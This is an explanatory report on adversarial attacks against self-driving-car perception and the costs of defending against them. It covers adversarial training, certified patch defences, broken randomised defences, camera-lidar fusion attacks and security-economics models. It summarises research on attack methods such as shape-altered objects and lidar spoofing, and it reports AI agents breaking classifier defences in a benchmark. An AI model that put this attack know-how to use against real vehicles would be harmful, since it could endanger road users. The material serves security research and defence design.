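$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is a picture, $y$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ a measure of its error. The inner step finds the change $\delta$ that causes the largest error without altering any colour value by more than $\epsilon$. The outer step adjusts the model to reduce that error. The most common limit is 8 steps on a brightness scale of 256.

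Researchers usually measure progress on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. *Robust accuracy* is the share of pictures that a model still classifies correctly after an attack has altered them. An ordinary network's robust accuracy is close to zero. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked an early adversarially trained model in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), and its robust accuracy was 47%. Bunzel surveyed 98 robust models in *VanillaBench* (2026), all tested on CIFAR-10 with the 8-step limit, and the best had a robust accuracy of 75.28%.

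That model classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, and found that the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the benchmark.

A rough calculation shows when the loss is worthwhile. Suppose an ordinary model gets every attacked picture wrong, all errors are equally harmful, and a share $p$ of pictures are under attack. The robust model makes fewer errors overall only if its gain on attacked pictures exceeds its loss on the others:

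$$0.7528\,p > 0.059\,(1-p), \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > 7\%$$

Few cameras are likely to face attacks that often. A manufacturer might still accept the loss if an error chosen by an attacker were much more dangerous than an ordinary one.

### How far more computing can go

Adversarial training is also expensive, because the computer has to attack each picture before learning from it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the cost of a typical training step at nine times that of an ordinary one. They trained models of eight sizes, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million artificial pictures of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results, one of which, for perfect training pictures, reduces to

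$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $L$ is the remaining error, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Larger models and more pictures shrink the first two terms, but $E$ stays the same however much computing the developer buys.

The formulas helped the team use computing more efficiently. One of their models beat the previous record holder by about one percentage point with the same amount of training compute and less than a third of the parameters. Their largest model reached 73.71%, a record at the time, and took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train.

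They projected that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. That is up to a billion times as much computing as their largest model used, so progress depends on better methods rather than more computing.

The human accuracy of 90.46% is a rough estimate. Three members of the research team labelled only the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best model, and the estimate assumes that they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly. The attack also targeted the model, so the figure doesn't show how well people would do against patterns designed to fool them.

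Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the pictures no longer had a fair answer because they had become ambiguous or now showed something else. Removing them raised the model's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. These pictures explain why neither score can reach 100%, but since the gap stayed at about 17 points, they don't explain why the model does worse than people.

A bigger problem for cars is that this training protects mainly against the kind of change it includes. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists poor transfer to other kinds of attack among the training's main limitations. A sticker or a projected light changes part of an image by far more than 8 steps, so a score of 75% on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of how a car would respond to one.

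### Guarantees against stickers

A *certified* defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the model's answer for a particular picture. For stickers, which researchers call *patches*, the limit is usually the share of the picture that the patch covers. According to *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), a single counterexample refutes a certified claim, whereas a claim about an average score already allows for some failures.

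*PatchCleanser* (2021) protects an image classifier from an adversarial patch by covering parts of the picture. The software classifies the picture repeatedly, each time with a mask in a different position. The positions are chosen so that at least one mask hides the whole patch, wherever it is. If all the answers agree, the software accepts that answer. If they disagree, it adds a second mask to the pictures that gave the minority answers. An answer that depends on the patch will change when the second mask covers it, while a correct answer should stay the same. If the model classifies the original picture correctly under every possible pair of masks, no single patch within the size limit can make the final answer wrong.

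Repeated classification takes more computing, since a defence that needed 36 positions would have to run the model at least 36 times per picture instead of once. *PatchCURE* (2023) tries to reduce this computing. It notes that the first defence of this kind, from *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020), needed too much computing for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

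*PatchGuard* (2020) could guarantee a correct answer for 89.0% of pictures in a ten-class test if the patch covered no more than 1% of the picture. On ImageNet, which is much harder, *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports results for a weaker guarantee, under which the software may raise an alarm instead of recovering the right answer. For patches of up to 2% of the picture, this guarantee holds for 70.1% of pictures with one type of model and 73.6% with another. The best earlier methods in the comparison reached 64.9% and 57.8%. Settings that certify more pictures also cause more false alarms, which in a car could mean unnecessary braking.

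The permitted patch size resembles a jamming margin, because the defence is guaranteed to work up to a known limit and may fail beyond it. The limit, 2% of the picture, is small for a road sign. If software crops the camera's image to the sign, a sticker covering a tenth of the sign covers about a tenth of the cropped picture, five times the limit. The proofs also cover only single pictures and a model that names one object, not a complete driving system.

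### Is secret randomness like a spreading code?

Some defences give a model a secret random element, which at first seems similar to a radio's secret code. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposed shuffling a picture's pixels according to a secret key before the model classifies it. Other researchers had the model make a new random choice for every picture.

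One such defence enlarged the picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame, which gave 12,528 possible combinations. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and thought that attacking a larger set of random choices would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model got the picture wrong all ten times.

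An attacker normally calculates how each pixel should change to increase the model's error. If the model makes random choices, the attacker can repeat the calculation for a sample of those choices and average the results. Averaging over ten choices reduced accuracy to 0% against a defence that switched off random parts of the network. The sampling error in this average shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of choices sampled, and hardly depends on how many choices exist. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that exponentially more random choices may not make an attack exponentially harder.

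An attacker can prepare for all the random versions of a classifier at once by exploiting what they have in common. Every version has to recognise the same stop sign, so their average is still a working classifier. A jammer can't use this method against spread spectrum, whose codes are sequences of plus and minus ones. All the possible codes average to zero, so preparing for every code at once leaves the jammer with nothing useful to send.

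Defences other than randomness have also given false protection. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven mainly obstructed the attacker's calculations, without making the model's answers much more stable. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The remaining two defences used adversarial training.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that for any fixed classifier, some randomised classifier does better against an attacker in their model. The proof doesn't guarantee that adding randomness to a particular classifier will help. In their experiment, randomisation gave 55% accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training, but fixed classifiers have since passed 75%.

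Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, tested whether three well-known defences succeeded because of their randomness. One of them, *diffusion purification*, adds random noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to remove it, ideally along with the attacker's pattern. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with new noise each time, 67% with the same noise every time, and 88% when it rotated among only three noise patterns. Most of the protection therefore came from cleaning the picture rather than from the randomness.

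Lucas and colleagues also found that randomness helps an attacker who can try again. A fixed model gives the same answer every time for the same picture. If a randomised model classifies an altered picture correctly 99% of the time, the chance that it does so 100 times in a row is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### When could a secret help?

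For a secret key to work like a spreading code, a pattern that fools the model under one key would have to fail under most others. The attacker would also have to be unable to learn the key, and unable to keep trying until an attack succeeded. These conditions are hard to meet in a product that anyone can buy and test.

Keyed defences have had mixed results. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) reported that its method withstood an attack averaged over 30 guessed keys. *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) pointed out that some attacks don't need the key. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) acknowledged that carefully designed attacks could bypass the earlier method, and proposed a new one.

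Cryptography can provide protection if the input carries a code. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) proved this for artificial problems in which each input includes a digital signature and an error-correcting code. A road authority could perhaps print signed codes on traffic signs, although an attacker could copy a whole sign and put it up elsewhere, as in meaconing. Signed codes would not protect a camera's recognition of pedestrians and parked cars, which carry no signature.

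A manufacturer could also give each car a different key, so that an attacker couldn't be sure that a pattern developed on one car would work on the next. The attacker would then save less work by reusing patterns, but only if the keys produced different weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they would, since it finds that related defences can share weaknesses.

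### Records and broken defences since 2024

The highest recent score on the standard CIFAR-10 test comes from a randomised model. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63%, slightly above the best result in Bunzel's survey for the same limit, without the heavy computation of adversarial training. The test averaged over 20 random choices.

The results for an earlier randomised defence are a reason to wait for tougher tests. The defence combined predictions from several resolutions of a picture and classified about 62% of pictures correctly under a standard set of attacks. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, cut that to 11% using only known techniques, including averaging over up to 100 random choices. On CIFAR-100, a similar test with 100 classes, the score fell from 48% to 14%.

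Attackers' results need checking as well. A bug in the first version of that study allowed changes larger than the limit. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* gave a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 with the correct limit, above 14% but still less than half the original score.

The table shows how other defences performed in stricter tests. The rows use different pictures and attacks, so figures can be compared only within a row. The diffusion figures come from separate evaluations.

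| Defence | Reported in | Accuracy in the easier test | Accuracy in the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion purification | 2025 | 45.8% | 16.8% |
| Disguising the model's output scores | 2026 | 61.7% | 41.5% |
| Detecting and correcting attacks on CLIP | 2026 | 39.6% | 27.2% |

In the diffusion tests from *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), accuracy fell to 16.8% only after the evaluators controlled the random noise, which is some evidence that hidden randomness can help. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) used a simple change of tactics against an older defence in the test of output scores. The CLIP defence from *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) still helped somewhat, since the undefended model scored only 0.3% under the same attack.

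Diffusion purification makes attacks more expensive. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that attacking a simplified version took two data-centre graphics processors two days and cut its worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per processor, that would cost about $200. The defender has to run an image generator on every picture, which could easily cost more across a fleet of cars. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) has since reduced the memory that such attacks need.

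*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines guarantees, practical robustness and the ability to protect large models. Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that were claimed to work. Certified defences are the exception, but only within their narrow limits. *MRCert* (2026) still uses methods from 2023 and 2024 as the baselines to beat.

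Breaking a defence also takes less expert work than before. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty published defences that later tests showed to be ineffective, and note that researchers no longer consider breaking a single one a contribution. They built a test, *AutoAdvExBench*, in which AI agents read a paper and its code and try to break the defence without help. In the paper's final version, the agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of simplified ones written for teaching. One 2024 model broke 13% of the real defences and a 2025 model from the same company broke 30%, so today's models would probably do better. These agents altered image files, not physical objects, and they had the defence's code, which an attacker with a roadside sticker usually lacks. A manufacturer has the code and could use the same kind of agent to test a defence before installing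 it.

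## Does combining sensors raise the attacker's cost?

A sticker that fools a camera doesn't change the shape a lidar measures, and laser light that blinds a lidar may leave the camera's image usable. A car with both sensors could use one when an attacker disables the other, much as a vehicle that loses satellite navigation can fall back on its own instruments. Self-driving cars commonly use *sensor fusion*, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings. Whether fusion raises the attacker's cost depends on what the attacker wants and how the software handles conflicting sensor data.

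### Either sensor, or both?

Suppose a car has a camera and a lidar, each with its own list of detected objects. Under an *either rule*, the car reacts to an object if at least one sensor reports it, so an attacker has to defeat both sensors to hide a pedestrian but fool only one to fake a pedestrian. Under a *both rule*, the car reacts only if both sensors report it, so the attacker has to defeat only one sensor to hide a pedestrian but fool both to fake one.

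Suppose also that every attack works, and that fooling the camera costs $100 and fooling the lidar costs $10,000, whether the attacker wants to hide an object or fake one. These dollar figures are invented.

| Sensors and rule | Cost of hiding an object | Cost of faking an object |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | $100 | $100 |
| Lidar alone | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Camera and lidar, either rule | $10,100 | $100 |
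| Camera and lidar, both rule | $100 | $10,100 |

If fooling the camera costs $C_c$ and fooling the lidar costs $C_l$, an attack that must fool both sensors costs $C_c + C_l$, while an attack that needs to fool only one costs the smaller of the two. Suppose the camera costs $100 to fool and the lidar $10,000. Adding a lidar to a car that had only a camera makes the first kind of attack about 100 times as expensive, but the second kind still costs $100. Adding a camera to a car that had only a lidar lowers the cost of the second kind from $10,000 to $100.

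A designer combining two sensors can choose whether hiding an object or faking one stays easier for the attacker. Missing a pedestrian is usually worse than stopping for nothing, which favours reporting an object when either sensor detects one. But this rule also produces more false reports when there is no attack. Suppose each sensor misses 5% of real objects and reports a false one in 1% of scans, and that these errors are independent. Accepting a detection from either sensor cuts misses to 0.25% but raises false reports to about 2%. Requiring both sensors to agree cuts false reports to 0.01% but raises misses to almost 10%.

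With a third sensor, the designer no longer has to leave one attack cheap. If the car reacts only when at least two of the three sensors detect an object, an attacker has to fool two of them to hide an object or to fake one. Adding a radar that costs $1,000 to fool would raise the cost of the cheapest attack from $100 to $1,100.

### When the costs add up

These sums assume a separate attack on each sensor. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) considered using a sticker against the camera and a laser against the lidar. They concluded that combining the two would add their costs together, be easier to notice and require precise timing.

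The cost rises further if the attacks are unreliable. If each attack works half the time and the two are independent, both succeed a quarter of the time. Under the either rule, hiding an object would cost an average of $10,100 / 0.25 = $40,400 per success, compared with $200 for a car with only a camera.

The costs of defeating each sensor don't add together if a single object defeats both, or if one sensor has so much influence that the other hardly matters. Whether one sensor will dominate is hard to predict because many fusion systems have no explicit rule for disagreements. In *late fusion*, each sensor has its own detector, and software matches the two lists of objects. In *feature-level fusion*, one neural network receives partly processed data from both sensors and learns from examples how to combine them. Its designers don't specify how it should handle disagreements, so researchers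 have to test what it does.

### An object that both sensors miss

Cao and colleagues set out to make a single object that both the camera and the lidar would miss. They changed the shapes of a traffic cone, a toy car and a bench by a few centimetres each. Changing an object's shape alters both the camera image and the laser echoes, whereas adding a sticker alters only the image.

The researchers used computer graphics to add each object to 100 recorded street scenes. An attack counted as a success only if both the camera's and the lidar's detectors missed the object, so that no rule for combining their detections could recover it. The success rate was 91% to 100%, depending on the object and the detectors. In a simulation at 30 kilometres an hour, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one.

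There is less evidence from physical tests. A lidar on a real car detected an ordinary box in 84 of 99 scans and an altered one in only 1 of 108, but that test had no camera. Physical tests that combined lidar with a camera used only a miniature road, where the detectors found an ordinary cone at 19 of 20 positions and a small altered cone at 2.

An attacker who uses this method needs one object instead of two attacks, but making the first one still takes substantial resources. Random changes of about the same size worked only 8% of the time, so the attacker has to design the object carefully. The researchers also had complete knowledge of the detectors. Objects designed for one pair of detectors worked on other pairs about 75% of the time, which would save some of that work. Printing the metre-high cone at full size would have required an industrial printer, which is one reason the team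 used a miniature. As with stickers, further copies would cost only the printing.

The method is also narrower than blinding a sensor, because it hides only the object the attacker brings, so it can't make a car miss a pedestrian. Cao and colleagues tested it only on late fusion. The best defence they tried smoothed the sensor data, which cut the attack's success rate to 66% while the system still detected every ordinary cone.

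### When fooling one sensor is enough

Feature-level fusion can fail even when one sensor's data are accurate. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six fusion models through the camera alone, leaving the lidar data unchanged. They chose the camera because printed patterns cost less than equipment for attacking a lidar. A pattern on an object cut the average detection score (the model's confidence, on a scale of 0 to 1) from 0.728 to 0.156. A camera-only model's score fell further, from 0.955 to 0.095.

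All six models therefore behaved roughly as if they followed the both rule, since defeating the camera was enough to hide an object. This is surprising because such models usually depend more on the lidar. In normal conditions, lidar-only models detect objects much better than camera-only ones.

The models differed more when the pattern lay on the road instead of on the object. Four were almost unaffected. The other two became much worse at detecting objects across the scene, and the worse affected one fell from 0.824 to 0.353 on a standard accuracy scale that also runs from 0 to 1. A manufacturer could avoid that weakness by choosing a different model, without buying more sensors.

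Cheng and colleagues also tested a printed pattern, but not on a moving car. They photographed pedestrians near the pattern and used the photographs to replace images in an existing recording. The recording's lidar data showed other people in similar positions. The average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217.

An attack through the lidar alone is harder, but it can also succeed. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first simulated simple spoofing, which ignores what the camera can see. Fusion was a good defence against this kind of spoofing, which generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fusion models. The fourth did worse, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

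They then simulated false points in the same direction as a real car but at a different distance. Because a single camera doesn't measure distance, the software can match the camera's image of the real car to the false points. Under the both rule, the attacker has to fake only the lidar's half of the deception because a real car supplies the camera's half. However, the false object has to be in line with a real one, which limits where the attacker can put it.

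The researchers tried many settings against each model, and for almost every car 15 to 40 metres away, at least one setting produced a false detection. An attacker wouldn't know in advance which setting would work on a particular car, so this doesn't mean that nearly all attacks would succeed. Hiding the real car was harder. On all but one model, about half the cars at 35 metres could be hidden by at least one setting.

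Hallyburton and colleagues also tested whether the errors would last. A tracker accepted eight of ten false detections over two seconds and then predicted a collision in just over a second. When the researchers ran Apollo on recorded sensor data containing the false points, it braked hard for an object that wasn't there.

The physical demonstration used a stationary lidar, the same 16-beam model used in most early research. Timing randomization would probably weaken the attack, but it might not be a complete defence, since a rough cluster of points worked about as well as the outline of a car.

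### If both sensors receive false signals

In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) considered an attacker who sends false signals to the camera and the lidar at once. Their detector reported the false object in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%). The rate was 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians.

Khan and Hasan inserted a picture of the object into each stored image and a matching cluster of points into the stored lidar data, without using any attack equipment. Their success rate therefore assumes that both physical attacks have already worked and that their signals match. If a real attacker managed that one time in ten, the overall success rate would be about 8.6%. Khan and Hasan acknowledge that the attacker would have to keep the signals aligned while the car moved, but they leave building the equipment to future work and don't estimate what this would cost.

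It is also unclear how much the camera contributed. Khan and Hasan describe a system that adds information from the image to each lidar point, then passes the points to PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues list as a lidar-only detector. *Cross-Modal Phantom* doesn't report how often the false points or the false picture would have worked alone. If the points alone had succeeded in 85% of scenes, the experiment would provide little evidence about fusion.

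The false objects came from recordings of real cars and pedestrians, so a good detector should find most of them. It would help to know how often the same detector finds real objects at the same distances. Its scores for the false pedestrians were also fairly low. Khan and Hasan counted any score above 0.5 as a detection, and the median score for the 166 false pedestrians detected was 0.56. With a threshold of 0.6, at most 83 of the 200 attempts (about 42%) would have counted.

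### How errors fade or grow

An attacker's error has to survive fusion and then affect the car's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers and had two experts draw a diagram for each attack, showing the conditions under which its error would pass from one stage to the next. To get through fusion, an error in one sensor usually has to dominate the combined estimate. For example, if an attacker removes an object from the lidar data but the camera still detects it, the attack may achieve nothing.

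In a system that combines several sensors, the one it relies on most can change from moment to moment. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack on such a navigation system that sent the vehicle off the road by spoofing satellite navigation when the system happened to rely on it most.

Later stages can stop an error that fusion lets through. One study in the review found that it was much harder to keep a prediction wrong for six images in a row than for one. Apollo also smooths each object's path, and it may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. According to Zhang and colleagues, this would stop a published attack that relies on a false prediction about a parked car.

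Fusion can also introduce new errors because it depends on the sensors' timing. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second, a widely used fusion model put objects in the wrong places and missed a car 10 metres ahead, even though both sensors had recorded the scene accurately. In another test, an error of less than a metre in the vehicle's estimate of its own position made a second car seem about to accelerate towards it. These were individual demonstrations on recorded data, so they don't show how often such errors would occur.

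The diagrams don't give probabilities either. Fifteen specialists reviewed a sample and mostly found them accurate, but only about half were satisfied with how the diagrams represented uncertainty. The review also leaves out end-to-end driving models.

Researchers have seldom tested attacks against sensor fusion. Zhang and colleagues counted 59 attacks on object detection or localization, of which only 4 were tested on a system with fusion. Khan, Islam and Hasan surveyed 48 studies and found 7 that attacked fusion. Of those 7, 3 attacked one sensor and 4 attacked several.

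In their survey, Khan, Islam and Hasan attribute the shortage partly to expense. Attacking several sensors at once takes synchronised equipment, knowledge from several fields and access to fusion software that companies rarely share. This is some evidence that fusion also makes it harder for attackers to get started, although an attacker needs only one method that works and doesn't have to meet a laboratory's safety rules. Khan and his colleagues also criticise papers that recommend fusion as a defence against a new attack without testing that defence.

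### Checking the data for contradictions

Software can look for signs that an object is false before the car reacts to it. Hallyburton and colleagues tested three such checks against false points placed in line with a real car. All three look for contradictions within the lidar data.

| Check | What it looks for | Tested on | Attacks caught | Real objects wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | Laser light that passes through a supposedly solid object | Four fusion models | 0–0.2% | Not stated |
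| SVF | Points that look wrong from the car's viewpoint | One lidar-only model | 9.7% | Not stated |
| ShadowCatcher | A missing "shadow" behind the object, where no laser light should reach | Four fusion models | 9.5–42.2% | 64.4–96.9% |

ShadowCatcher caught the most attacks on one model, but it also rejected 96.9% of real objects on that model, so it would have been useless in traffic. The results may be somewhat unfair to its designers, who had reported better results, because Hallyburton and colleagues had no code available and had to rebuild the checks. They attribute the difference partly to the designers' use of the objects' true positions, which a car on the road doesn't have.

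A check meant to protect a detector can also give an attacker a new target, because the attacker can fool the check instead of the detector. In simulation, false points made one such check, CARLO, reject a real car 50 metres away in more than 40% of attempts.

A fourth check, LIFE, compares the camera with the lidar. Its designers reported that it worked well against simple spoofing. Hallyburton and colleagues argue, but didn't measure, that it would miss false lidar points in line with a real car, because it compares the sensors mainly in the camera's flat view, where the points and the car overlap. A check that also compared distances, using radar for example, should be harder to evade.

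These results are from 2021, but the problem was still open in 2026, when Khan, Islam and Hasan named the lack of defences that check sensors against each other as one of the field's main gaps.

Any such check needs a very low false-alarm rate. At ten scans a second, a check that wrongly flagged one scan in a thousand would raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Requiring five alarms in a row would remove nearly all false alarms if they were independent, but it would delay the response by about half a second.

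If the car slows down whenever its sensors disagree, an attacker has to fool both to hide a pedestrian without slowing the car. But an attacker who only wants to hold up traffic can fool whichever sensor is cheaper to attack, which costs $100 in the earlier example.

### What a second sensor costs the defender

A consistency check is mostly software, while an extra sensor adds to the cost of every car. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a manufacturer sells 100,000 cars. Adding a $500 sensor to each would cost $50 million in total, while a check that cost $5 million to develop would add $50 per car. Hallyburton and colleagues note that cameras are cheaper than lidars and radars but don't give prices. The sensors must also be precisely aligned with one another, and combining their raw data takes a lot of computing.

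Better detection can justify part of the expense of fusion. In Cheng and colleagues' tests without a pattern, the six fusion models scored between 0.724 and 0.886 for accuracy, while the camera-only model scored 0.519. A company that already buys a lidar for better detection pays only for the additional software to protect its cars through fusion. A company that sells cars with only cameras must also pay the full price of the second sensor.

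That money is better spent on a different kind of sensor than on another camera, which the same sticker could fool. Cao and colleagues suggest adding radar, or placing more cameras and lidars at different points on the car. But they warn that radar can't fundamentally prevent their attack, because an object's shape affects radar echoes too. Khan, Islam and Hasan cite a later study whose specially made objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar at the same time, so even three different sensors don't guarantee that the attacker has to pay for three separate attacks.

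## Who ends up spending more, the attacker or the defender?

A manufacturer pays to protect every car it sells, while an attacker pays only to attack a few. Which side spends more therefore depends partly on how many attackers there are. Models from security studies and economics can help show which side spends more, but they were not designed for vehicle sensors, so their assumptions need checking.

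### One ratio for every attack?

In security studies, the academic study of war and other threats to states, the *offence-defence balance* is the relative ease of attacking and defending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes a typical definition from 1995. By that definition, if a state has to spend $3 million on its forces to defeat a neighbour that has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. The cost-exchange ratio divides the defender's spending by the attacker's, so for the same war it would be about one-third.

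Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this definition implicitly assumes that the ratio is fixed, so that $6 million would be just enough to defeat $2 million, and that success is all or nothing. Neither assumption fits attacks on perception, because the tenth attack usually costs much less than the first, and a lidar attack may hide a pedestrian in most scans but not all.

Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, objects to using one ratio for all cyberattacks. Slayton's measure also includes what each side stands to gain:

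$$B_A - C_A \quad\text{compared with}\quad B_D - C_D$$

Here $B$ is the value of the operation to the attacker ($A$) or the defender ($D$), and $C$ is its cost. Each side's costs depend on how complicated its goal is and how well its organisation handles complicated technology. Slayton argues that attackers seem to have the advantage mainly because their goals are simpler and many defenders manage their systems badly. A company can reduce that advantage by checking software for common errors before release and installing updates promptly.

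Causing physical damage is harder than breaking into a network. Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. The attackers had to learn how Iranian engineers ran their centrifuges, which took expensive and risky espionage because much of that knowledge wasn't stored on any computer. Slayton concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. These cost estimates are rough because the budgets for covert operations aren't public. Both sides valued the programme at far more than they spent, so even an expensive attack may have seemed worthwhile.

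Attacks on cars get harder in a similar way. Putting false points in a lidar scan is easier than making a car hit a chosen obstacle, because the error must persist through the tracker and planner to cause the collision. But a car is easier to study than an enrichment plant, since anyone can rent one. Causing any crash is also much simpler than harming a particular passenger.

Slayton's view hasn't settled the wider argument. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars seem to lean towards thinking cyberspace favours attackers but have reached no consensus.

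### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens to the balance as both sides increase their spending. In one of their models, a system has $N$ flaws. The attacker finds $A$ of them on average and the defender finds $D$, and the attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. As long as neither side has found every flaw, the expected number of usable flaws is

$$A\left(1-\frac{D}{N}\right)$$

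The table shows the result for a system with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort.

| Flaws found by each side | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides have made little effort, they seldom find the same flaws, so extra effort on both sides helps the attacker. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, further effort helps the defender. Suppose there are ten flaws and the defender has found five. The attacker then has to find two to expect one usable flaw, so the defender's effort, counted in flaws found, is 2.5 times the attacker's. That ratio falls to 0.9 once the defender has found nine, because the attacker then has to find all ten.

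The model leaves out new flaws, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and the cost of repairing flaws. It also assumes that the two sides search independently. If both used similar automated tools and tended to find the same flaws, the defender would do better than the table shows.

For machine perception, the result depends mostly on how large $N$ is. An attacker has a limited number of ways to predict when a lidar will fire, and randomizing the timing counters many of them at once. But Lohn wrote in 2020 that even the best-trained models have a "seemingly infinite supply" of imperfections. If $N$ is enormous, $D/N$ stays close to zero, and the attacker can use almost every flaw it finds, no matter how much the defender spends.

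Lohn also judged that retraining a model costs more than finding a new attack on it, and compared the flaws that attacks exploit to hardware faults, which are much harder to fix than ordinary software bugs. If retraining cost $1 million and a new attack cost $50,000, a manufacturer that retrained its model after every attack would spend 20 times as much as the attacker each time.

A manufacturer can, however, address many flaws at once. A tracker that keeps a stop sign in memory can defeat many different stickers, including some nobody has designed yet. Lohn recommended protecting the whole system in this way, with redundant components and a chance for people to intervene. This avoids much of the expense of repeated repairs, but only for errors that the rest of the system can correct.

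### How much protection is worth buying?

A defender can spend more than the attacker and still make a sensible purchase. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, compare the cost of protection with the loss it prevents. Let $v$ be the chance that an attack succeeds without extra protection and $S(z)$ the chance after the firm has spent $z$. Let $L$ be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that somebody attempts one. The firm's net benefit is

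$$\big(v - S(z)\big)L - z$$

The firm should keep spending until one more dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assume that each additional dollar buys less protection than the one before. For two broad families of the function $S$, they proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds $1/e$, or about 37%, of the expected loss $vL$. They also found that a very vulnerable asset may not be worth protecting, because reducing the risk can cost too much. An old lidar with a predictable firing pattern could be an example, if replacing it would cost more than the losses from the attacks this would prevent.

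The 37% ceiling isn't universal. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives cases in which the best amount to spend approaches 50% of the expected loss and, after relaxing one technical condition, others in which it approaches 100%. In the extreme cases, every dollar removes nearly the same amount of risk until almost none is left. The original model's smooth curves also don't fit a sensor feature with a fixed price, which the manufacturer either buys or doesn't. Such a feature is worth buying whenever it prevents more loss than it costs.

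Gordon and Loeb still recommend the figure as a general guide. Their new paper with Lei Zhou, described in the University of Maryland's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), applies the model to attacks that use AI. They advise firms to keep updating their estimates of the probability of attack, the potential loss and the effectiveness of protection.

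Some of the model's other assumptions matter more for vehicles. It covers one threat in one period, and it excludes catastrophic losses, which a firm would reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid. It also fixes the probability of an attack, so attackers never give up or switch to another method.

### A fleet of 100,000 vehicles

Every number in the following example is illustrative. A manufacturer can add a $20 protection to each of 100,000 vehicles, at a total cost of $2 million. Over the fleet's lifetime, each attacker would carry out ten successful attacks if the vehicles had no protection, and would spend $50,000 on equipment, labour and failed attempts. A successful attack here is one that changes what the vehicle does. The loss that the protection prevents is

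$$\text{attackers} \times 10 \times \text{loss per attack} \times \text{share stopped}$$

| Attackers | Loss per attack | Share stopped | Attackers' total spending | Loss prevented | Net benefit of the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20,000 | 50% | $0.5 million | $1 million | −$1 million |
| 10 | $20,000 | 90% | $0.5 million | $1.8 million | −$0.2 million |
| 10 | $100,000 | 50% | $0.5 million | $5 million | +$3 million |
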